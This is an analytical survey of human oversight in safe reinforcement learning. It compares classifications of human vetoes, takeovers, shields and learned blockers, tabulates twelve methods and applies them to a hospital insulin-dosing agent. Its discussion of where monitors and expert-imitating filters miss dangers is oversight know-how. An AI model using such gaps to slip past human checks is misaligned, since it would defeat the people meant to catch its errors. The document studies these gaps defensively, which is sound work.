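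The surveys by Najar and Chetouani and by García and Fernández both draw on a 1981 framework in which a machine receives advice, converts it into a usable form, adds it to its existing knowledge and evaluates it. García and Fernández classify teacher advice only by how the agent receives it. Najar and Chetouani also classify how the agent uses it, but combine the last steps into one. As a result, neither classification has a category for checking whether the expert was right.

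### Human-in-the-loop RL: phases and dimensions

Retzlaff and colleagues divide human involvement by when it happens. They adapted their four phases from models of software development and machine-learning projects, and illustrate them with a forestry robot:

| Phase | What people do | Forestry example |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Define the problem, the states, the actions and the reward | Specify a reward for navigation |
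| Learning | Give feedback, advice, preferences and demonstrations | Tell the robot whether a path is passable |
| Evaluation | Test the policy and decide whether it is ready | Send the robot to an unreachable place to see how it reacts |
| Deployment | Use the robot and decide where it should work | Help the robot when it asks |

The phases cover a system's whole life, including deployment, which García and Fernández's two branches leave out. The phases are not mutually exclusive because, as Retzlaff and colleagues stress, developers may return to earlier ones. For example, a robot that continues to learn after deployment is in two phases at once.

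Some methods also don't fit into a single phase. Preference learning appears under both development and learning. The survey discusses shields under evaluation, even though the shields it describes keep agents within safe boundaries during training and use. Within the learning phase, demonstrating a task and pressing a "bad" button are in the same category, although they require very different things of the expert.

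*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes each kind of feedback along nine dimensions rather than placing it in a single category. The dimensions are intent, expression form, engagement, target relation, content level, target actuality, temporal granularity, choice set size and exclusivity. For example, rating one grip and rating a whole evening's work differ in temporal granularity. Even if each dimension had only two values, there would be 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations.

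The researchers developed the dimensions in stages. They began with 18 papers on feedback in natural language, added 22 on human feedback in RL, and then searched by keyword for work published between 2008 and 2024. The final survey covered 141 papers. Every paper had to fit the scheme, and significantly different approaches had to fall under separate dimensions.

This is good evidence that the scheme covers published work, but it doesn't show that the dimensions are independent. For example, an interface with only two buttons determines both how an expert expresses herself and how many options she has. The scheme also focuses on feedback that an agent can learn a reward from. An emergency stop that halts a robot's arm has no obvious place in it if no algorithm learns from the stop, even if the stop prevents serious harm.

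Metz and colleagues also list seven qualities of good feedback: expressiveness, cognitive ease, definiteness, context independence, precision, unbiasedness and informativeness. These affect how easily a person can give feedback and how much an agent can learn from it. Timeliness isn't on the list, although even a precise and unbiased warning is useless if it comes too late to prevent harm.

### One technique, one purpose

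García and Fernández's main comparison table of safe RL methods has 30 entries, and 11 of them use teacher advice, more than any other group. The table compares methods by learning algorithm, problem size, form of risk and exploration strategy. For four of the 11, the entry under "risk" is "human", meaning that a person decides what is dangerous. But the table doesn't record how that person decides, how long they have to watch or how often they are wrong.

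García and Fernández discuss the weaknesses of human teachers. A teacher may step in once and then do nothing in a very similar situation, or change her mind about what is risky while the agent is still learning. They conclude that risk detection should be automatic. This is reasonable if a person is one of several possible risk detectors, but less convincing for dangers that nobody foresaw.

Safety has the smaller role in human-in-the-loop surveys. Najar and Chetouani mention dangerous exploration as a drawback of autonomous learning and refer readers to García and Fernández. They add that human feedback can make exploration safer, but none of their categories depends on whether it does. Retzlaff and colleagues give safety more weight, making it the focus of the evaluation phase. But the measures they recommend for each phase assess explanations, for example their faithfulness to the model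 or the mental effort they require. None of these measures tracks accidents.

Two other surveys show the same pattern. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) started with 237 articles from 2011 to 2022 found on Google Scholar and kept 134 after a check of titles and abstracts. It classifies collaborative systems along five axes: design patterns, levels and parties, capabilities, interactive methods, and algorithms. Its introduction lists safe RL as one of several "specific domains" to which researchers have applied collaborative RL.

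*Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its framework on trust, usability and understandability. It reviews five groups of methods: learning from feedback, learning from demonstrations, shared control, asking humans questions, and explainable RL. These groups overlap. For example, ThriftyDAgger, in which a robot asks a human to take over and learns from the takeover, belongs to at least three. Safety is not a main focus, but it is most prominent in a case study about ethical constraints on a robot's movements.

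The asymmetry arises because safe RL surveys compare a human teacher with other ways to avoid harm, such as a worst-case criterion, while human-in-the-loop surveys compare one kind of human input with another. An engineer who wants to know which kinds of human input prevent harm, and how much human time each kind takes, needs both comparisons.

### Attempts to cover both fields

In *A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors*, Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues (2023) propose three stages, which they compare to a child growing up. A robot first explores without causing harm (safe exploration), then learns what people want (safety value alignment), and finally works alongside them (safe collaboration). Their examples include a human who intervenes to prevent a catastrophe, a robot that learns from human judgements, and a robot that hands someone an object.

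The order of the stages is debatable. A robot that doesn't know its owner treasures a chipped mug can't explore safely around it, so safe exploration already requires some value alignment. An expert who stops the robot near the mug contributes to both stages by preventing the damage and revealing what she cares about. The stages are therefore more useful for classifying a robot's goals than for classifying kinds of human help.

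Gu and colleagues also observe that most conventional methods for safe robot learning involve no human interaction. Those with a human teacher rarely let the robot send information back. They argue that two-way communication could save human time, for example if the robot asked questions and explained its behaviour. They also grade environments on a scale from trusted (known and stable) through unstable and uncertain to unknown. This scale could help an engineer judge how far to rely on a filter whose guarantee depends on an accurate model.

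Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez organise their survey by the part of the RL system that a method affects, with separate sections on optimising the policy, adding data and knowledge, and putting a human in the loop. The last covers people who replace a robot's actions, models trained to do this for them, advice, and the comparisons used to train chatbots. They describe the human as usually sitting between the agent and the environment, which fits a person who replaces actions but not one who compares finished answers.

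The same expert also appears in several sections of the survey. Her demonstrations come under additional data. Her emergency stop comes under exploration because the survey discusses it as part of MASE, an exploration method that assumes such a stop is available. A model that blocks actions after she has left comes under human-in-the-loop.

*Humans as Safety Constraints* (2026), a preprint from Makerere University in Uganda, comes closest to classifying human input by what it does for safety. It reviews 100 studies from 2010 to 2025 using PRISMA, a standard for systematic reviews, and focuses on critical systems such as medical robots and industrial control. It names four human roles: preventive, corrective, advisory and normative.

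In the kitchen, one could call the expert preventive when she keeps the robot away from the wine glasses, corrective when she steers the arm back, advisory when she recommends a grip, and normative when she decides how many breakages are acceptable. One action can fill two roles, as when steering the arm back both corrects the robot's course and prevents a glass from breaking.

"Constraint" also seems too strong a word for advice, because a constraint rules out some policies, while a robot that may ignore a recommendation can still follow any policy. The framework covers only the overlap between the two fields, leaving out automatic shields and people who only help a robot learn faster.

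Even a simple case shows how differently these schemes sort the same event. Suppose the expert blocks a full-force grip before the robot carries it out, and the robot uses a gentler one instead:

| Classification | Where the block belongs | What else belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| García and Fernández | Exploration, under advice that the teacher initiates | Rewards from a person, typed rules |
| Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez | Human-in-the-loop | Comparisons of chatbot answers |
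| Najar and Chetouani | Unclear, because the robot has chosen the action but not yet carried it out | Suggestions if it counts as guidance, criticism if it counts as feedback |
| Retzlaff and colleagues | Learning, if it happens during training | Praise and demonstrations |
| Gu and colleagues | Safe exploration | Methods with no human involvement |

Each of these categories also contains methods that work very differently from a block. An engineer who knows only the category can't tell whether the expert acts before the glass breaks or whether the robot can ignore the expert.

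## A joint classification, tested on difficult cases

An engineer can recover this missing information by asking six questions about any method:

1. What does the expert supply?
2. Which part of the decision process does it change: the state, the action, the reward, the cost or the policy?
3. When does it arrive?
4. Who starts the exchange?
5. Which of the four safety claims does the method make, and has anyone proved it?
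6. What does the method assume about the expert?

These questions combine distinctions from existing surveys with others the surveys leave out. They are only a proposal, and researchers would have to test them on far more than the twelve methods below before relying on them.

Whether the robot can ignore the expert also depends on what her input changes. If she changes the action, her choice takes effect whatever the robot has learned, but if she changes the reward, the cost or the policy, the effect depends on how well the robot learns from her input.

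### Why each question is needed

Metz and colleagues required each dimension of their scheme to relate to how people communicate with AI. A joint classification also has to cover shields and cost limits, so it needs another test. Each of its six questions should separate at least two methods that the other five would group together.

Two systems that ask about imagined behaviour show why it matters what the expert supplies. In ReQueST, described in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), the user marks each step of an imagined run as good, neutral or unsafe. In DROPJ, by Kazantzidis and colleagues, the user compares two imagined clips. Both systems learn a reward before deployment and aim to keep training safe without proving a limit on the risk. But if a car drives on the grass in both clips, ReQueST's user can mark the driving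 in both as unsafe, while DROPJ's training target is the same as it would be for two equally good clips.

The part of the decision process that the expert's input changes also matters. Suppose an engineer lists invalid actions before training. She can use the same list either to prevent the agent from choosing those actions or to subtract a penalty from its reward when it does. As the masking experiments showed, the agent may learn much less well from penalties.

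MoP-RL, which Kazantzidis and colleagues describe as a version of ReQueST that uses comparisons, differs from ordinary preference learning in the timing of expert feedback. In ordinary preference learning, the robot has to break a glass before the expert can reject the clip, whereas in MoP-RL the glass breaks only in a simulator.

If an expert is skilled and always alert, HG-DAgger and an earlier method, SafeDAgger, differ mainly in who starts a takeover. In HG-DAgger, the expert does. *TubeDAgger* (2025) explains that SafeDAgger trains a separate model to predict whether the robot's action will be close enough to the expert's, and lets the robot act only if so. The expert doesn't have to watch, but if the model wrongly predicts that the action is close enough, the robot stays in control. Kelly and colleagues mention a method called Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which either can start a takeover,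 the expert by stepping in or the robot by requesting a demonstration.

The question about safety claims separates two ways of training chatbots. The method in *Safe RLHF* (2023) limits the average harm of a chatbot's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on that method, but points out that it gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet the limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. Even so, being 95% sure that average harm is below a limit does not mean being 95% sure that no answer will cause a catastrophe.

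TAMER and COACH learn from the same "good" and "bad" button presses but make different assumptions about the expert. Only COACH assumes that a rating depends on how the robot has been behaving. Coroiu and colleagues describe how people also respond to the robot as it adapts to them, so the expert changes during training.

The questions are not fully independent. For example, if the expert starts the exchange, the method must assume that she notices the danger. Input that arrives after an action cannot prevent it, so timing limits which safety claims are possible.

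### Twelve methods compared

| Method | What the expert supplies | What it changes | When it arrives | Who starts | Safety claim | Assumption about the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action pruning | A list of bad actions, or rough Q-values | Action, reward | Before each action | Expert | The agent never executes a listed action (proved) | Her list is complete, or her Q-values are accurate enough |
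| Human intervention RL | Vetoes and safe replacements | Action, reward | Before each action, early in training | Expert | Aims at no catastrophic action | She spots every danger in time |
| HG-DAgger | Takeovers | Action, policy | During training | Expert | None | She reacts quickly and steers well |
| RLIF | Takeovers, mainly their timing | Action, reward | During training | Expert | None | She steps in when the robot does badly |
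| RIFT | Emergency stops and a prior policy | Reward, policy | Before and during training | Expert | None; the proof concerns the number of stops | She mostly stops bad behaviour |
| HIL-SERL | Examples of success, demonstrations, takeovers | Action, reward, policy | Before and during training | Expert | None | Her corrections are useful, though not perfect |
| Preference learning | Comparisons | Reward | After the behaviour | Algorithm | None | She usually picks the better clip |
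| Safe RLHF | Comparisons and harm labels | Reward, cost | Between rounds of training | Algorithm | The final policy meets a limit on average cost (not proved) | She can tell harm from unhelpfulness |
| ReQueST | Labels for imagined behaviour | Reward | Before deployment | Algorithm | Aims at no catastrophe while learning the reward | She recognises danger in a simulation |
| Help-seeking with a mentor | The action she would take | Action | Before the action | Agent | The added probability of catastrophe approaches zero (proved) | Her policy is fixed and learnable, and carries over to similar inputs |
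| Shield | A specification and a rough model of the environment | Action | Before training | Nobody | No violation in training or use (proved) | Her specification and model are correct |
| Constrained RL | A cost function and a limit | Cost | Before training | Nobody | Usually that the final policy meets the limit in expectation | Her cost function covers every harm |

Some systems need more than one answer to a single question in the classification. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, in which the operator typically records about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure to train a classifier that supplies the reward. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations and corrects the robot as it practises. An error in the examples could teach the robot the wrong goal, while an error in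 one correction may do little harm.

The table also reveals a close relationship between Safe RLHF and constrained RL. Both change the cost, but in Safe RLHF the cost comes from people's judgements. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) shows how these judgements become a number. It treats a "harmful" label as a comparison between the answer and an imaginary reference answer. If the reference answer has a cost of 0 and an answer has a cost of C, the Bradley–Terry model gives

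P(the expert labels the answer harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−C)).

An answer with a cost of 2 therefore has an 88% chance of a "harmful" label, and one with a cost of −2 has a 12% chance. Answers count as safe if their cost C is at most 0. With this cost, training the chatbot becomes a constrained MDP.

### When a classifier replaces the person

In human intervention RL, a classifier called the Blocker eventually takes over from the person. Saunders and colleagues write that "the human retires" then. One could argue that the whole run is still human-in-the-loop, because the Blocker applies the person's decisions.

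It is more useful to classify the two periods separately. While she is blocking actions, the system has a human in the loop who can respond to a danger nobody has seen before. Afterwards, it has an automatic filter trained on her past decisions, and she is no longer there to respond to new dangers. People were briefly back in the loop when the researchers later corrected the Road Runner labels.

By the same reasoning, *UniIntervene++* describes a human-in-the-loop system even though a learned agent handles most interventions, because a person can still take over. How much protection this gives depends on whether that person is watching.

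### When the expert writes a specification

Alshiekh and colleagues remark that a shield can be seen as a teacher who provides safe actions only when necessary. The engineer who writes the shield's specification is an expert in the sense used here, because her knowledge of the dangers reaches the agent. If she writes the specification before training and never changes it, she is not in the loop, so the shield is expert input without human-in-the-loop RL. If she watches the robot and tightens a rule after a near miss, she joins the loop at that moment.

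Abel and colleagues present their work as human-in-the-loop RL, but in their experiments a program took the human's place. Under this distinction, the experiments are closer to shields than to live vetoes. They show that blocking works when someone can write the rule down in advance.

Saunders and colleagues argue that hand-coded rules don't scale to complex settings with many kinds of accident. To build a shield, an engineer also has to describe the environment well enough to plan ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before anyone could detect that something had gone wrong. A live expert can often recognise such a situation without a formal model, but she has to do so early enough to prevent the accident.

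### When a takeover only speeds up learning

Robotics researchers and driving researchers describe very similar takeovers in different ways. Luo and colleagues say they use human corrections in HIL-SERL to "accelerate the learning process". They credit safety during training to a low-level controller, which limits how hard the arm can push on contact. By contrast, Li and colleagues present takeovers in driving as a way to reduce unsafe exploration.

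A takeover should count as a safety method if it prevents harm, regardless of who holds the controls. An operator who steers a robot away from a child is preventing harm, while one who steers it out of a corner because it is wasting time is helping it learn. HIL-SERL's operators may do both, since Luo and colleagues also recommend intervening when the robot approaches a state from which it cannot recover. But the paper reports only successes and training time, so it gives no evidence about harm.

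In one HIL-SERL task, a robot learned to whip a single block out of a Jenga tower. The movement was too fast for anyone to correct, so the robot received 30 demonstrations and no live corrections. It succeeded in every test, which shows that people can help a robot learn very effectively without protecting it during practice.

When Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car with simulated obstacles, one person supplied corrections through an auxiliary steering wheel while a separate safety driver monitored the car throughout. A report that mentioned only "human intervention" would omit the safety driver, who was responsible for preventing a real crash.

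Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe RL" in the literature: performing consistently, respecting constraints, pursuing the right objective, and allowing a human to intervene. HIL-SERL is safe in the last sense because the operator can take the controls, but an engineer worried about injuries needs to know whether it respects constraints.

### When a model imitates the expert's judgement

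Reward models, Blockers and automatic takeover systems all imitate an expert to some degree, but they can only apply what they learned from her earlier answers. Their output is therefore not equivalent to her judgement, since she can also change her mind, ask for more information or notice something that was never in the data.

HG-DAgger trains a policy and also learns a threshold for the robot's "doubt", which is high when several copies of the policy disagree about what to do. Kelly and colleagues record the doubt each time a human takes over and set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. They use the threshold to assess the finished policy, and suggest that future systems could use it to decide when a more cautious controller should take over.

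Suppose the last quarter contains four takeovers, at doubts of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The threshold is then their average, 0.5. A system that handed over control only above 0.5 would have missed the first two. More generally, if the values are spread evenly around their average, the system would miss about half of the expert's takeovers. A lower threshold would catch more of them but cause more false alarms, and it still wouldn't help with dangers in which the robot remains confident.

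A model of the expert should therefore count as a separate component, with its own error rate and its own answer to each of the six questions. This also applies to the simulated experts in many experiments.

### Where research is crowded

In the most common combination, the expert starts the takeover during training and the paper makes no safety claim. HG-DAgger, RLIF and HIL-SERL are examples. At least five more papers, all on robot manipulation, appeared between June and November 2026: *HiL-ResRL* (2026), *Res-HIL* (2026), *ReF-HIL* (2026), *UniIntervene++* and *Q-OIL*.

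The systems differ mostly in what the algorithm does with a takeover. *HiL-ResRL* and *Res-HIL* both start with a policy that imitates demonstrations and train a second policy to add corrections to its actions. *Res-HIL* uses the timing of takeovers to shape the reward, as RLIF does, and trains the second policy on the human's actions, as HG-DAgger does. Many of these systems have almost the same answers to the six questions, so a researcher choosing among them would also need to compare their learning algorithms.

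Practical reasons probably explain much of the crowding. A robot arm with a force limit can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone, and success is easy to count. Dangerous events are rarer, harder to stage and more expensive to study.

### Why some combinations are missing

A combination missing from a table of twelve methods may still exist elsewhere. For example, no method in the table lets the agent start the exchange and the expert veto its choice, but *Parenting* (2019) describes one that does. The agent pauses when its surroundings are unfamiliar, may show a human a video forecast of its options, and acts only once the human has approved one. The human can therefore reject a bad action without watching all the time.

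Some combinations are impossible. A person who judges real behaviour afterwards cannot guarantee that the robot never causes a catastrophe, because by then it may already have caused one. Judging imagined behaviour only partly solves this problem, because the simulator has to learn from recordings of real behaviour. In their tests of ReQueST, Reddy and colleagues used recordings of random behaviour, which would be dangerous to collect with a real car.

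Live takeovers with a proved limit on the total risk are also missing from the table, but they are possible. A simple proof could assume that the supervisor has a known miss rate. Suppose a robot faces 50 dangerous moments during training and the supervisor independently misses each with a probability of 1%. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the supervisor could miss only about one in 5,000. Showing this with 95% confidence would take roughly 15,000 dangerous moments without a miss, so the evidence would be very hard to collect.

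None of the twelve methods lets the expert change the state, which looks more like neglect. An expert could tell a help-seeking agent which features matter, such as whether a mug is fragile or whether a child is nearby. This might take her much less time than answering thousands of questions. It would not protect the agent if she forgot a feature, but it could make her other answers much more useful.

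The table also contains no method that models how an expert changes in response to the robot. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with a mentor whose policy is fixed. If the mentor becomes more trusting as the agent improves, and so approves riskier actions, the agent is compared with a less safe standard. *ReF-HIL* cites a 2026 paper on learning from inconsistent interventions, so researchers have begun to study part of this problem. Inconsistency is easier to handle than growing trust, however, because random errors can average out, while growing trust biases every answer in the same direction.

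### Choosing a method for a dosing agent

Suppose a hospital wants an agent to adjust insulin infusions for 12 intensive-care patients once an hour. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar enough to cause permanent brain damage, while giving too little is usually less urgent. Plaut and colleagues mention a human doctor supervising AI doctors as one use of help-seeking, but the hospital has other options.

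The safety claim is the best place to start because it rules out the most methods. A limit on average harm would allow an occasional fatal overdose, so the hospital needs some absolute rules, such as a maximum dose and no increase when blood sugar is low. It also needs the total risk from subtler mistakes to be small. These requirements rule out HG-DAgger, RLIF, RIFT, HIL-SERL, preference learning, Safe RLHF and ordinary constrained RL as the main safeguard, although some could still improve the agent's performance.

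The safeguard has to act before the pump changes the dose, which narrows the choice further. Doctors could use ReQueST or DROPJ beforehand to judge simulated treatments, with a simulator built from past patient records. But those records probably contain few severe overdoses, the cases where accuracy matters most, so the simulator may predict them least accurately.

The agent makes 12 × 24 = 288 decisions per day. If a doctor needs two minutes to review each one, live vetoes would take her 9.6 hours a day. If the agent asks about only 5% of its decisions, she answers about 14 questions a day in under half an hour. This favours having the agent start the exchange, provided it can recognise when it needs help.

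The hospital must also consider what kinds of input its doctors can give. A doctor can state the dose she would give and write down absolute limits. She would find it much harder to say how many hours of slightly high blood sugar are as bad as one seizure, so a single reward function is a poor way to capture her judgement. A shield can enforce her limits, and a help-seeking agent can use her recommended doses.

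She should also help choose the state. Two patients with the same blood sugar may need very different doses if one has kidney failure or has just stopped eating. If the agent's input leaves this out, the agent will treat them as identical and may confidently apply advice about one to the other. But including more information weakens the published guarantee for help-seeking. With ten numbers per patient, the guarantee is still very weak after a million decisions, so the hospital couldn't rely on the proof alone.

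The hardest problem is that the theory assumes a mentor with a fixed policy, while doctors work in shifts and disagree. The hospital could make everyone follow one written protocol, but engineers could then program the routine cases. The agent would ask mainly about exceptions, where the protocol helps least and doctors probably disagree most. The agent also needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer. Neither continuing an infusion nor stopping it is safe for every patient, so doctors would also have to specify in advance what the agent does while waiting.

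The most promising design is therefore a shield for the absolute limits and an agent that asks a doctor about unfamiliar patients. Testing cannot replace the shield. If doctors reviewed 10,000 of the agent's doses and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 were dangerous. But the agent chooses about 105,000 doses a year, so this would still allow more than 30 dangerous doses each year.

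Changing a single answer can lead to a very different choice. If the same hospital wanted an agent to schedule physiotherapy sessions, a bad decision might waste an hour but would rarely cause lasting harm. The safety question would then rule out almost nothing, so staff could compare finished schedules and the agent could learn from their preferences.
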